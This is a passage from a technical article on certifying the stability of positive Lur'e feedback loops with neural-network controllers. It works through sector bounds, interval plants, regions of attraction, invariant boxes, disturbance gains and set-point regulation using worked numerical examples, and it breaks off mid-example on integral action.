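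A Lur'e system is a linear plant in feedback with a static nonlinear function $\varphi$ about which we know only a sector bound, meaning that the ratio $\varphi(y)/y$ stays between two constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In 1949 M. A. Aizerman asked whether linear gains alone could test such a loop. He conjectured that, for a plant with one input and one output, $x' = Ax + B\varphi(Cx)$ is stable for every such $\varphi$ if $x' = (A + kBC)x$ is stable for every constant gain $k$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

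*The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2020) traces the question to work on steam engines. In 1877 Vyshnegradsky derived stability conditions for an engine governor from a linearized model and conjectured that they were sufficient for any starting state. Andronov and Maier later proved this for the governor, and Aizerman asked the same question about Lur'e systems in general. In 1952 Krasovsky published a counterexample with two states whose solutions go to infinity. R. E. Kalman's 1957 variant, which also bounds the slope of $\varphi$, is also false.

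The nonlinear loop follows a linear system whose gain, $k(t) = \varphi(y(t))/y(t)$, changes with the output. A system that switches between two stable matrices can still diverge, and a nonlinearity can cause such switching because its gain depends on $y$. Drummond, Guiver and Turner report in *Aizerman Conjectures for a class of multivariate positive systems* that the conjecture fails for some loops, which tolerate large constant gains but lose stability under arbitrarily small nonlinear ones.

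In a positive loop, the timing of changes in the controller's gain does not cause instability. For $y \ge 0$, any controller in the sector can be written as $\Phi(y) = \Sigma(y)\,y$ with $\Sigma_1 \le \Sigma(y) \le \Sigma_2$. The loop is therefore a linear system whose matrix varies within a Metzler interval, and one weighted sum of the states decreases under every matrix in that interval.

Drummond and colleagues used this property of positive systems to prove a theorem for any number of inputs and outputs. Churilova had proved a narrower version in 2010, in which each actuator responds only to its own sensor. A neural network usually mixes all its inputs, so it needs the general form. The theorem also allows $\Phi$ to change over time, so it applies to a network that keeps learning during operation, provided the sector bound holds at every moment.

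### The interval certificate and its proof

Montazeri and Siami extended the theorem to interval plants. Let $B$ and $C$ be known and nonnegative, let $A$ lie anywhere between $A_{\text{low}}$ and $A_{\text{high}}$, and let the network satisfy $\Sigma_1 y \le \Phi(y) \le \Sigma_2 y$ for $y \ge 0$. Suppose that

$$A_{\text{low}} + B\Sigma_1 C \ \text{ is Metzler} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{high}} + B\Sigma_2 C \ \text{ is Hurwitz}.$$

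Then, for every plant in the interval and every controller in the sector, nonnegative starting states stay nonnegative and decay to zero exponentially.

**The states stay nonnegative.** As in the linear case, we add a small $\delta > 0$ to every derivative and every starting value. Consider the first moment at which some state $x_i$ of this modified loop reaches zero. The other states are still nonnegative, so $y = Cx \ge 0$ and the sector bound applies. Since $B \ge 0$, it gives $B\Phi(y) \ge B\Sigma_1 Cx$, and hence

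$$x_i' \;\ge\; \sum_{j \ne i} (A + B\Sigma_1 C)_{ij}\,x_j + \delta \;\ge\; \delta.$$

The diagonal term drops out because $x_i = 0$. The remaining coefficients are at least as large as the corresponding entries of $A_{\text{low}} + B\Sigma_1 C$, which are nonnegative. As before, the positive derivative means that no state can reach zero. A network with tanh or ReLU activations is Lipschitz, so the modified trajectories converge to the true one as $\delta \to 0$, and the true one is therefore nonnegative.

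Drummond and colleagues' main proof doesn't use $\delta$ and shows only that $x_i' \ge 0$, which leaves the case $x_i' = 0$ open. They also sketch a comparison with the linear system $x' = (A + B\Sigma_1 C)x$, which covers this case.

**The weighted sum decays.** Let $M = A_{\text{high}} + B\Sigma_2 C$. Its off-diagonal entries are at least those of the lower matrix, so $M$ is Metzler as well as Hurwitz. By the column test there are a vector $v > 0$ and a rate $\varepsilon > 0$ with $v^\top M \le -\varepsilon v^\top$. Since $x \ge 0$,

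$$x' = Ax + B\Phi(Cx) \;\le\; A_{\text{high}}x + B\Sigma_2 Cx = Mx.$$

For $V = v^\top x$, this gives $V' \le v^\top Mx \le -\varepsilon V$, so $V$ decays at least as fast as $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, and therefore so does every state.

If the sector bound holds only on a limited range of $y$, the proof is valid only while the outputs stay in that range. It does not establish which starting states keep them there.

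Both conditions are necessary for every loop in the class to be positive and stable. The linear controllers $u = \Sigma_1 y$ and $u = \Sigma_2 y$ both lie in the sector. If $A_{\text{low}} + B\Sigma_1 C$ is not Metzler, the lower endpoint with $u = \Sigma_1 y$ drives some state negative, and if $M$ is not Hurwitz, the upper endpoint with $u = \Sigma_2 y$ does not decay. The certificate is conservative only because the actual network may never produce the worst gain in the sector, or the actual plant may never have the worst entries in the interval.

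### When the upper matrix is exactly on the boundary

If the dominant eigenvalue of $M$ is zero, exponential decay can fail even though no trajectory diverges. An example is $x' = -x + \tanh(x)$. The sector for $\tanh$ is $[0, 1]$, so the upper matrix is $M = -1 + 1 = 0$. Near zero, $x' \approx -x^3/3$, which gives $x \approx \sqrt{1.5/t}$ for large $t$. Starting from 1, the state is still about 0.1 after 150 time units.

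Drummond and colleagues prove that in this case the states remain bounded if every state influences every other under $M$, directly or through other states. The states converge to zero if, in addition, $A + B\Sigma_1 C$ is Hurwitz and the controller's output stays strictly below $\Sigma_2 y$ for nonzero $y$. If the controller varies over time, the convergence result also requires a uniformity condition.

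### Plants that are not positive on their own

The theorem does not require $A$ to be Metzler. Only the closed loop must preserve nonnegativity, so a controller with positive gains can supply what the plant lacks. Take two states that suppress each other:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -5 \\ -5 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This plant is neither positive nor stable, since its eigenvalues are $4$ and $-6$. Let the controller measure both states and act on both, with $B = C = I$ and

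$$\Phi(y) = \begin{bmatrix} 5y_2 + 0.5\tanh(y_2) \\ 5y_1 + 0.5\tanh(y_1) \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each cross gain lies between 5 and 5.5. The lower closed-loop matrix is $-I$, which is Metzler. The upper one has $-1$ on the diagonal and $0.5$ off it, so its eigenvalues are $-0.5$ and $-1.5$. The loop is therefore positive and stable from every nonnegative initial state.

This freedom exists only when $\Sigma_1$ has a positive entry. If all its entries are zero or negative, $B\Sigma_1 C$ cannot raise the off-diagonal entries of $A_{\text{low}}$, so those entries must already be nonnegative. Montazeri and Siami also assume that the part of the plant matrix acting on the present state is Metzler. That assumption matters for loops with delays, but the proof above does not need it.

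The condition $B \ge 0$ can be relaxed too. A pump that moves liquid from tank 1 to tank 2 has the input column $(-1, 1)$. Write $B = B^+ - B^-$ with both parts nonnegative. For $y \ge 0$,

$$(B^+\Sigma_1 - B^-\Sigma_2)\,y \;\le\; B\Phi(y) \;\le\; (B^+\Sigma_2 - B^-\Sigma_1)\,y,$$

and the proof goes through with these bounds in place of $B\Sigma_1 y$ and $B\Sigma_2 y$. Suppose tank 1 has no drain, tank 2 drains at rate 1, and the controller measures $y = x_1$ and pumps at a rate between $y$ and $2y$. The lower and upper matrices are

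$$\begin{bmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The lower matrix is Metzler and both eigenvalues of the upper matrix are $-1$, so both tanks drain. The upper matrix describes a pump that delivers twice what it removes. This is harmless here, but in a loop where liquid also flows back, it could make the test fail even though the loop is stable.

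A negative entry in $C$ is harder to handle, because the output can then be negative, where the sector bound does not apply.

### The running example with the trained network

For outputs between 0 and 4.5, the network that Montazeri and Siami trained has the sector bound $[-3, -2.44]$. Since $BC$ is a matrix of ones, the closed-loop bounds come from subtracting 3 from every entry of $A_{\text{low}}$ and 2.44 from every entry of $A_{\text{high}}$:

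$$\begin{bmatrix} -8 & 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -10 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & -8 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad M = \begin{bmatrix} -6.44 & 3.56 & 2.56 \\ 4.56 & -8.44 & 3.56 \\ 2.56 & 3.56 & -6.44 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The lower matrix is Metzler. Every row of $M$ sums to $-0.32$, so $M$ passes the row test with $w = (1,1,1)$ and is Hurwitz. The row sums also imply that the largest state decays at a rate of at least 0.32 for every plant in the interval.

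The columns of $M$ sum to $0.68$, $-1.32$ and $-0.32$. The vector of ones thus fails the column test, although it passed when the controller was $u = -3y$. If nearly all of the total is in state 1, the output $y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ may rise at first. Unequal weights repair the test. With $v = (11, 9, 10)$,

$$v^\top M = (-4.2,\ -1.2,\ -4.2),$$

so $V = 11x_1 + 9x_2 + 10x_3$ decays at a rate of at least $1.2/9 \approx 0.13$. The left eigenvector of $M$, about $(37.0,\ 30.9,\ 33.5)$, gives the full rate of 0.32.

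The same calculation covers other networks for this plant. The smallest off-diagonal entry of $A_{\text{low}}$ is 4, so the lower gain can be as low as $-4$. The row sums of $A_{\text{high}}$ are 7, so the upper gain must satisfy $7 + 3\sigma_2 < 0$, or $\sigma_2 < -7/3 \approx -2.33$. If an engineer retrains the network and its sector stays within these limits, the certificate $w = (1,1,1)$ remains valid.

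The upper limit on the gain is tight. If a network's gain at some output $y$ is above $-7/3$, all three states of the upper-endpoint plant grow at $x = (y/3,\ y/3,\ y/3)$.

The trained network's weakest gain, $-2.44$, is quite close to this limit, which leaves little margin for actuator and sensor errors. At that gain, the loop tolerates entries of $B$ and $C$ that are only about 2.2% too low, because $7 - 3(2.44)(0.978)^2 \approx 0$. With $u = -3y$, it tolerates entries that are 11.8% too low.

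All 400 of Montazeri and Siami's simulated runs decayed to zero, which is consistent with the theorem but provides little evidence about the worst case. Randomly drawn plants tend to be closer to the center of the interval than to its upper endpoint. The plant at the center has row sums of 5.5, so even at the network's weakest gain its closed-loop row sums are $5.5 - 7.32 = -1.82$, and it decays almost six times as fast as the certified rate.

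### A second proof, and trajectories that approach each other

Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo (2022), in *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited*, handle the positive case differently. They treat the controller's signal $u = \varphi(y)$ as a free variable that must satisfy the sector bound, and add that bound to the Lyapunov inequality with a multiplier $\tau \ge 0$. Their result covers a single signal with a lower gain of zero, but a nonzero lower gain $\sigma_1$ can be moved into the plant by replacing $A$ with $A + \sigma_1 BC$.

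For a linear Lyapunov function and nonnegative states, the argument is short. Let $0 \le u \le \kappa y$, and suppose $v > 0$, $\tau \ge 0$ and $c > 0$ satisfy

$$v^\top A + \tau C \le -c\,v^\top, \qquad v^\top B \le \tau/\kappa.$$

Then

$$V' = v^\top Ax + v^\top Bu \;\le\; -cV - \tau y + \frac{\tau}{\kappa}u \;\le\; -cV,$$

where the last step uses $u \le \kappa y$. For a fixed $c$ these inequalities are linear in $v$ and $\tau$. Setting $\tau = \kappa v^\top B$ turns them into the column test for $A + \kappa BC$, so the two proofs lead to the same condition.

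The multiplier approach gives more Lyapunov functions. Proskurnikov and colleagues show that a suitably weighted $p$-norm works for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, whereas earlier proofs typically used $p = 2$. If the sector bound also holds at negative outputs, these norms work for initial states of either sign.

They also prove Kalman's variant for positive systems. If the bounds hold for the slopes of $\varphi$, and not just for the ratio $\varphi(y)/y$, any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability* (Piengeon and Guiver, 2024) extends this to several inputs and outputs and to loops with external forcing. Under a periodic disturbance, for example, trajectories from different initial states converge to the same response, although the loop has no fixed state to return to. *A note on incremental stability of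 externally positive Lurie systems* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2025) proves a version that requires the plant's impulse response $Ce^{At}B$ to be nonnegative, but not its states.

A stability condition based on slope bounds is harder to satisfy than one based on sector bounds. Consider the plant $x' = 1.5x + u$ with the two-neuron network $u = -2\tanh(x) - \tanh(0.5x)$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. The sector $[-2.5, -1.985]$ gives closed-loop rates between $-1$ and $-0.485$, so every trajectory decays. The slopes of the network range from $-2.5$ to $-1.233$, so the closed-loop slope reaches $1.5 - 1.233 = 0.267$, which is positive. Two trajectories that start at 1 and 0.9 fall at initial speeds of 0.485 and 0.504, so the gap between them widens at first, although both decay to zero.

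### What a symmetric sector can prove

The global bound $\pm\Gamma$ of Montazeri Hedesh and Siami can certify a loop only if the plant is already positive and stable. The same limit applies to any sector with $\Sigma_1 \le 0 \le \Sigma_2$, because such a sector contains the controller $u = 0$. A proof that covers every controller in the sector must therefore also cover the plant without control.

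This argument does not depend on positivity, so a semidefinite program that uses only this sector for the whole network cannot certify an unstable plant either.

Raising the entries of a Metzler matrix never lowers its dominant eigenvalue, so the decay rate certified from $A + B\Gamma C$ is also at most that of the plant alone. A symmetric bound can therefore show at most that connecting the network does not destabilize a stable plant.

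The two-state example in Montazeri Hedesh and Siami illustrates this. The plant is

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 1 \\ 3 & -5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = I,$$

and the network's printed bounds are $\pm[2.75,\ 1.47]$. These give the lower and upper matrices

$$\begin{bmatrix} -6.375 & 0.265 \\ 0.25 & -6.47 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -3.625 & 1.735 \\ 5.75 & -3.53 \end{bmatrix}.$$

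The lower matrix is Metzler, and the upper one has eigenvalues of about $-0.42$ and $-6.74$, so the loop is stable as they conclude.

The printed matrices are different, however. The lower matrix has rows $(-5.41,\ 0.40)$ and $(2.17,\ -6.18)$, and the upper matrix has eigenvalues $-1.70$ and $-6.69$. These numbers fit bounds of about $\pm[0.83,\ 1.18]$. The mismatch does not change the conclusion, but the printed values overstate the guaranteed decay rate by a factor of four. They also make the margin look larger than it is. If the bounds were 10% larger, the entry 0.25 would become negative and the test would fail.

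Without any controller, the plant's state decays at a rate of 3.27, nearly eight times the certified 0.42. The network was trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, a linear controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. With the paper's weights for that sum, the regulator is roughly $u = -0.11x_1 - 0.13x_2$, which raises the decay rate only to about 3.4. The global bound allows gains on $x_1$ and $x_2$ about 26 and 11 times as large, with either sign. If the network imitates the regulator well, a local bound that keeps the sign of the gains should be much tighter.

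Bounding the gain on each output separately helps even when the bound is this loose. The older complex Aizerman conjecture holds for all linear plants, but it bounds the gain by a norm. For a plant like this one, it requires stability under every real gain matrix whose norm is at most that of $[2.75,\ 1.47]$, about 3.12. The matrix $[1.47,\ 2.75]$ has the same norm but gives the loop an eigenvalue of about $+0.15$, so the norm test fails on a loop that the entrywise test certifies.

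## Starting states, set points and safety limits covered by the certificate

The certificate for the whole loop proves that nonnegative states decay to zero. The set point is rarely zero, however, and an engineer also needs to know how large the starting state may be and how high each state can rise before it settles.

### What "global" means for a positive system

The loop theorem of Drummond and colleagues guarantees that the loop converges from every nonnegative starting state, however large. They call such a loop "positively globally exponentially stable". The theorem assumes the sector bound only at nonnegative outputs, so it gives no guarantee once an output is negative.

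A controller with a single ReLU neuron can stabilize a plant from positive starting states but not from negative ones. Let the plant be $x' = 2x + u$ and the controller $u = -3\max(x, 0)$. The ratio $u/x$ is $-3$ at every positive $x$, so the loop there is $x' = -x$ and the state converges to zero. From $x(0) = -1$, the neuron outputs zero, so the loop is $x' = 2x$ and the state diverges.

With one measured output, the certificate covers starting states of either sign if the bound holds on both sides of zero. If $\Phi(y)/y$ stays between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for negative $y$ too, then along any trajectory the loop is a linear system $x' = (A + \sigma(t)BC)x$ with $\sigma(t)$ in that range. Any starting state is the difference of two nonnegative vectors. Both vectors decay under this time-varying system, so their difference does too. The norms of Proskurnikov and colleagues also work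 for states of either sign under a two-sided bound.

If a network has no biases and its activation is odd, such as the hyperbolic tangent, then the network is odd, so a bound at positive outputs $y$ carries over to negative ones. If the outputs have different signs, the sector bound alone is not enough, and one has to show that $\Phi(y) = \Sigma(y)y$ for some matrix $\Sigma(y)$ between $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$.

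### Starting states under a local sector bound

A local sector bound holds only for outputs up to some limit $\bar y$, and a trajectory that starts below the limit can rise above it before it decays. We aim to certify part of the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its equilibrium.

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues work through a two-state example in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis*:

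$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -7 & 5 \\ 6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With a constant gain $\sigma$, the closed-loop matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -7+\sigma & 5+\sigma \\ 6+2\sigma & 1+2\sigma \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix is Metzler when $\sigma \ge -3$. Its determinant is $-37 - 29\sigma$ and its trace is negative for every negative $\sigma$, so it is Hurwitz when $\sigma < -37/29 \approx -1.2759$. The admissible gains therefore satisfy $-3 \le \sigma < -37/29$. Their trained network stays within these limits for outputs up to $\bar y = 12.2$, where its upper bound reaches $-1.276$.

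For the upper gain $-1.276$, the vector $v = (5, 12)$ just passes the column test, with both entries of $v^\top M$ equal to $-0.004$. So $V = 5x_1 + 12x_2$ falls as long as the output $y = x_1 + x_2$ is at most 12.2. Since $5y \le V \le 12y$ for nonnegative states,

$$5\,y(t) \;\le\; V(t) \;\le\; V(0) \;\le\; 12\,y(0).$$

If $y(0) \le \tfrac{5}{12} \cdot 12.2 \approx 5.08$, the output never exceeds 12.2, the sector bound always holds, and the state converges. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues report the limit as 5.12 because they round $5/12$ up to 0.42, but a certified limit should be rounded down.

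The same function certifies a larger set of starting states, because the middle of the chain requires only $V(0) \le 5 \cdot 12.2 = 61$. Every nonnegative start with $5x_1 + 12x_2 \le 61$ is therefore safe. This triangle has 2.4 times the area of the one given by $y(0) \le 5.08$, and it allows $x_1$ to start as high as 12.2 if $x_2$ starts at zero.

A shorter output range can also help. For gains at or below $-2$, neither column sum of the closed-loop matrix is positive, so the output never rises. If the network's gain stays at or below $-2$ up to some output $r$, every start with $y(0) \le r$ is safe. Trying several ranges and taking the union of the resulting safe sets can cover more starts.

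Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues state their estimate for any plant with a single output, using the ratio of the smallest to the largest entry of $v$. Their proof is right for $C = (1, 1)$ but not in general. Take

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 10 \end{bmatrix},$$

with a controller whose output is zero. The vector $v = (1, 1)$ passes the column test, so the published ratio is 1 and the output should never exceed its starting value. But from $x = (1, 0)$ it rises from 1 to about 3.7, because material moves into the state that the sensor weights more heavily. The correct ratio uses $v_j/c_j$ in place of $v_j$.

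In the running example, the sector $[-3, -2.44]$ holds for outputs up to 4.5. The weights $v = (10, 9, 9)$ give $v^\top M = (-0.32, -8.32, -0.32)$, so every nonnegative starting state with a total of at most $0.9 \cdot 4.5 = 4.05$ converges. Montazeri and Siami drew starting states with totals up to 4.5, so some lie outside the certified set. If the plant is the upper endpoint, all 4.5 units start in state 1, and the network has its weakest gain at that state, the total initially rises at a rate of about 3.1 and leaves the range in which the sector bound is known to hold. All their simulated trajectories converged, but the simulations are the only evidence of convergence from starting states like this one.

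### Why the larger quadratic region is weaker evidence

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues also give a much larger region for the two-state example, the states with $x^\top P x \le 32$ for

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1235 & 0.1323 \\ 0.1323 & 0.3919 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The algorithm increases the level step by step. At each level, it samples points on the boundary of the ellipse and checks, with the actual network, that the quadratic function is falling there. The function could still be rising between the finitely many points and ellipses tested. Even a complete proof on the outermost boundary would show only that trajectories stay inside, where they could still settle at another equilibrium or circle forever.

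The theorem does not fill these gaps, because the ellipse extends beyond the sector range. The ellipse contains the state $(16, 0)$, whose output is 16, and at outputs above 12.2 the network's gain is lower than the theorem requires.

We can recover a proof by shrinking the ellipse. On nonnegative states with $x^\top P x \le 18.3$, the output is at most 12.2. The printed $P$ satisfies the matrix inequality for the upper gain, and its entries are all positive, so the quadratic function falls everywhere in this smaller region except at zero. The region's area is about 48, compared with 31 for the triangle $5x_1 + 12x_2 \le 61$. The quadratic function therefore certifies a larger area than the linear one, but little more than half of what the sampled check suggests. With only two states, a verifier that splits the region into small boxes could probably determine whether the function also falls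 in the remaining area.

### Boxes that the state never leaves

Safety requirements often set an upper limit on each state. Let $M$ be the upper closed-loop matrix and let $w > 0$ satisfy $Mw \le 0$. Then a trajectory that starts in the box $0 \le x \le w$ never leaves it if the sector bound holds for all outputs up to $Cw$.

To see this, let $e = w - x$ be the remaining distance to the limits. Since $x' \le Mx$,

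$$e' = -x' \;\ge\; -Mx \;=\; Me - Mw \;\ge\; Me.$$

$M$ is Metzler, so the argument that shows the states stay nonnegative also shows that $e$ does. The same $w$ works for every plant in the interval and every controller in the sector.

In the running example, every row of $M$ sums to $-0.32$, so any equal limits on the three states work. In the box $0 \le x_i \le 1.5$, the states sum to at most 4.5, so the box just fits the network's range. In one set of simulations, Montazeri and Siami use starting states with entries between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, although their theorems cover only nonnegative starts. For the loop without delays, the two-sided argument above also covers these states if the network is an odd function.

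Unequal limits may fail the test. Suppose state 2 must stay below 0.5 and the others below 1. With all three at their limits, the bound on $x_2'$ is $4.56 - 4.22 + 3.56 = 3.9$, so state 2 can be pushed past its limit. A linear program can search for a smaller box that passes. Here $w = (0.51, 0.5, 0.51)$ passes, so the limit on state 2 nearly halves the allowed starting values of the other two states.

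Boxes and weighted sums certify different starting states. In the two-state example, $w = (9, 20)$ passes the row test. Scaling it until the output at the corner is 12.2 gives the box $x_1 \le 3.78$, $x_2 \le 8.41$. The starting state $(0, 8)$ is in this box but outside the weighted-sum triangle, where $x_2$ is at most 5.08.

These limits can be conservative. In the system $x_1' = -x_1 + 10x_2$, $x_2' = -x_2$, a trajectory starting at $(0, 1)$ takes $x_1$ up to 3.7, but the smallest invariant box containing that start allows $x_1$ to reach 10. To keep $x_1$ at or below 3 from $x_1 = 0$, the box test requires $x_2$ to start at 0.3 or less, although the true limit is about 0.8. The test is stricter because the box includes states where $x_1$ is near its limit while $x_2$ is at its highest, and this trajectory never reaches them.

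### Disturbances

Now add an unknown inflow to each state, which may vary over time but stays between zero and a fixed vector $d$. The loop satisfies $x' \le Mx + d$, and the same argument shows that the box $0 \le x \le w$ is safe if $Mw + d \le 0$. The smallest such box is

$$w = -M^{-1}d.$$

The limit $w$ has no negative entries because $-M^{-1}$ has none. A trajectory that starts outside this limit approaches it, with $x(t) \le w + e^{Mt}x(0)$, as long as the outputs stay in range. No smaller limit holds for the whole class of loops, because the upper-endpoint plant with $u = \Sigma_2 y$ and constant inflow $d$ converges to $w$.

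In the running example, an inflow of up to 0.1 per state gives $w = 0.1/0.32 \approx 0.31$ for each state. The plant at the center of the interval has row sums of $-1.82$ even at the network's weakest gain, so its limit is only 0.055. The sector range requires the limit on the total, $3d/0.32$, to be at most 4.5, so the certificate is valid for inflows $d$ up to 0.48 per state.

Disturbances that push states down are harder, since they can make a state negative. So can a sensor that reads too high, because the controller then removes more than it should. Drummond and colleagues treat both in the loop

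$$x' = Ax + B\Phi(Cx + r_1) + r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is the sensor error and $r_2$ acts on the states directly. They prove that states stay nonnegative if $r_1 \ge 0$ and $B\Sigma_1 r_1 + r_2 \ge 0$, and that the state is then bounded by a decaying term plus a multiple of the largest disturbance so far. With $\Sigma_1 = -3$ in the running example, a sensor that reads 0.1 too high can remove an extra 0.3 from each state per unit of time. The condition therefore requires an inflow of at least 0.3 to make up for it.

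### Peak gains and total gains

The matrix $-M^{-1}$ also determines two standard measures of how strongly a system amplifies its inputs. The $L_\infty$ gain compares the peak of the output with the peak of the input, and the $L_1$ gain compares their totals over all time. Briat (2012), in *Robust stability and stabilization of uncertain linear positive systems*, shows that both are easy to compute for a stable positive system

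$$x' = Ax + Ew, \qquad z = Cx + Fw.$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance and $z$ is the output of interest. The static gain $G_0 = F - CA^{-1}E$ maps a constant disturbance to the steady output it produces. The $L_\infty$ gain is the largest row sum of $G_0$, and the $L_1$ gain is its largest column sum.

A positive system's response to a short pulse is never negative, so the effects of a constant disturbance add up over time and never cancel. The worst case is therefore a disturbance held constant at its peak value. In a general linear system, a disturbance that oscillates at the right frequency can do more harm than a constant one.

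Briat also writes each gain as a linear program. The $L_\infty$ gain is below $\gamma$ exactly when some $\lambda > 0$ satisfies

$$A\lambda + E\mathbf{1} < 0, \qquad C\lambda + F\mathbf{1} < \gamma\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The first inequality is the box condition with a disturbance of size 1 in every input, and the second bounds the output at the corner of the box. For $n$ states there are $n + 1$ unknowns.

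If $M$ is the system matrix in the running example and the disturbance acts on each state separately, every row of $-M^{-1}$ sums to 3.125. This is the $L_\infty$ gain, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives the limit of 0.31 again. The columns sum to about 3.41, 2.86 and 3.10, so the $L_1$ gain is 3.41. If one unit enters state 1 at time zero, the integrals of the three states over all later time add up to at most 3.41.

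The proof for totals is a bookkeeping argument. Choose $v$ so that $v^\top M = -\mathbf{1}^\top$. Then $V = v^\top x$ satisfies

$$V' \;\le\; -(x_1 + \dots + x_n) + v^\top d(t),$$

and integrating over time bounds the accumulated states by the accumulated inflow. Piengeon and Guiver call this linear dissipativity and trace it to Ebihara and co-authors.

Briat points out that the gains of a linear positive system hold for inputs of any sign, even though the proof uses nonnegative inputs. This does not carry over to the neural loop, because the comparison $x' \le Mx + d$ uses the sector bound, which may fail once a disturbance drives an output below zero.

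### Set points other than zero

Let $x^*$ be the desired equilibrium, such as 20 degrees for a heating system or the target concentration for a drug, and let $z = x - x^*$ be the deviation from it. Deviations can take both signs even when all the states are positive. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Luré Systems*, notes that the difference between any two trajectories can also take both signs, and warns that a bounded gain may not imply a bounded gain for these differences.

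A sector bound measured from zero can be useless for a nonzero set point. For example, the network $-2\tanh(x) - \tanh(0.5x)$ brings the plant $x' = 1.5x + u$ to zero from every starting state between 0 and 1. Adding a constant input of 0.485 makes 1 an equilibrium, but the closed-loop slope there is $+0.267$, so small deviations grow. A state slightly below 1 drifts down to another equilibrium near 0.66, and a state slightly above 1 diverges.

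What matters is how the controller's output changes as $y$ moves away from $y^* = Cx^*$. Suppose that

$$\Phi(y) - \Phi(y^*) = S\,(y - y^*)$$

for some matrix $S$, which may depend on $y$ but always lies between $S_1$ and $S_2$. Bounds on the derivatives of $\Phi$ give such matrices. The deviation follows $z' = (A + BSC)z$. If $A + BS_1C$ is Metzler, only the diagonal coefficient of each row can be negative, and taking absolute values gives

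$$\frac{d}{dt}|z| \;\le\; N|z|, \qquad N = A + BS_2C.$$

The vector $|z|$ is nonnegative, so the results for positive systems apply to it. If $N$ is Hurwitz, the deviations decay. If $Nw \le 0$, states that start within $w$ of the set point stay within $w$ of it. Disturbances of either sign, up to $d$ in size, cause a deviation of at most $-N^{-1}d$ once the effect of the starting state has died out.

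Piengeon and Guiver prove a version of this for any two trajectories, using the bound $|f(y_a) - f(y_b)| \le \Delta|y_a - y_b|$. They move a fixed gain $K$ from the controller into the plant, and their result requires $A + BKC$ to be Metzler. Choosing $K$ halfway between $S_1$ and $S_2$ gives the same $N$ under a weaker condition, because the matrix need not be Metzler at the lower gain. Some states may then become negative even though deviations still shrink. Their local version allows the two outputs to come from different sets. If one set contains only $y^*$, it is enough to bound the slopes measured from the set point, and these bounds are often tighter than bounds on derivatives.

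In their 2025 note, Drummond and colleagues give explicit constants for a plant with one input and one output. If $|\Phi(y_a) - \Phi(y_b)| \le \delta|y_a - y_b|$, and the plant has static gain $G(0)$ from the controller and $G_e(0)$ from the disturbance, then the gain from a difference in disturbances to the resulting difference in outputs is at most

$$\frac{G_e(0)}{1 - \delta G(0)}.$$

The same number holds for peaks, totals and every $L_s$ norm in between, and for starting states of any sign.

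Miller computes the corresponding peak gain in discrete time and applies it to a population model with five age classes. With the slope parameter at 0.05, the gain from the disturbances to the oldest class is 5.07. Once the parameter reaches 0.125, the linear program has no solution. Miller draws a band of $\pm 0.51$ around the oldest class's undisturbed population of 0.82, and 20 simulated trajectories stay within it after an initial transient. The band uses a disturbance size of 0.1, the largest difference between two of the simulated disturbances. However, a band around the undisturbed equilibrium requires disturbances to be measured from zero, and these reach 0.2. The certified band should therefore be $\pm 1.01$, which gives no useful lower limit because it extends below a population of zero.

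### When the equilibrium is uncertain

So far we have assumed that $x^*$ is known. With an interval plant, each plant in the interval has its own equilibrium. In the running example, let the controller be $u = -3y + c$. The closed-loop row sums are $-3.5$ at the center of the interval, so $c = 3.5$ puts all three states at 1 there. But the row sums range from $-5$ to $-2$ over the interval, so the states of the true plant can settle anywhere from $3.5/5 = 0.7$ to $3.5/2 = 1.75$. Every plant in the interval is stable, but the steady-state error can be as large as 75%.

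For a neural controller, the same effect can be treated as a disturbance. If the true matrix differs from the nominal one by $E$, the deviation from the nominal set point satisfies the earlier equation with the extra input $Ex^*$. In the example, each entry of $E$ is at most 0.5 in absolute value, so the extra input is at most 1.5 per state. Dividing by the slowest rate, 2, gives a deviation of at most 0.75. This bound is exact for deviations above the set point but loose for those below it, which are at most 0.3.

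Biases have a similar effect. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that biases can shift the equilibrium or remove it, so they compare pairs of trajectories instead. Their loops may contain uncertain dynamics besides the network, and they give a counterexample in which trajectories approach each other without converging to a common point. This cannot happen if the plant and the controller are both fixed and the slope bounds hold everywhere, because the loop then shrinks the weighted distance between any two states by a fixed factor per unit of time and so has exactly one equilibrium.

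### Integral action

Integral action is the usual way to remove a steady error. The controller accumulates the error in an extra state, $\eta' = r - y$, where $r$ is the target, and adds $k\eta$ to its output. The loop can come to rest only when $y = r$. *Design of a synthetic integral feedback circuit* (2021) describes the benefit as automatically finding the correct equilibrium input under any constant disturbance.

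For the one-state plant $x' = ax + u$ with $a$ between 1 and 3, the controller $u = -4x + k\eta$ gives the closed-loop matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} a - 4 & k \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

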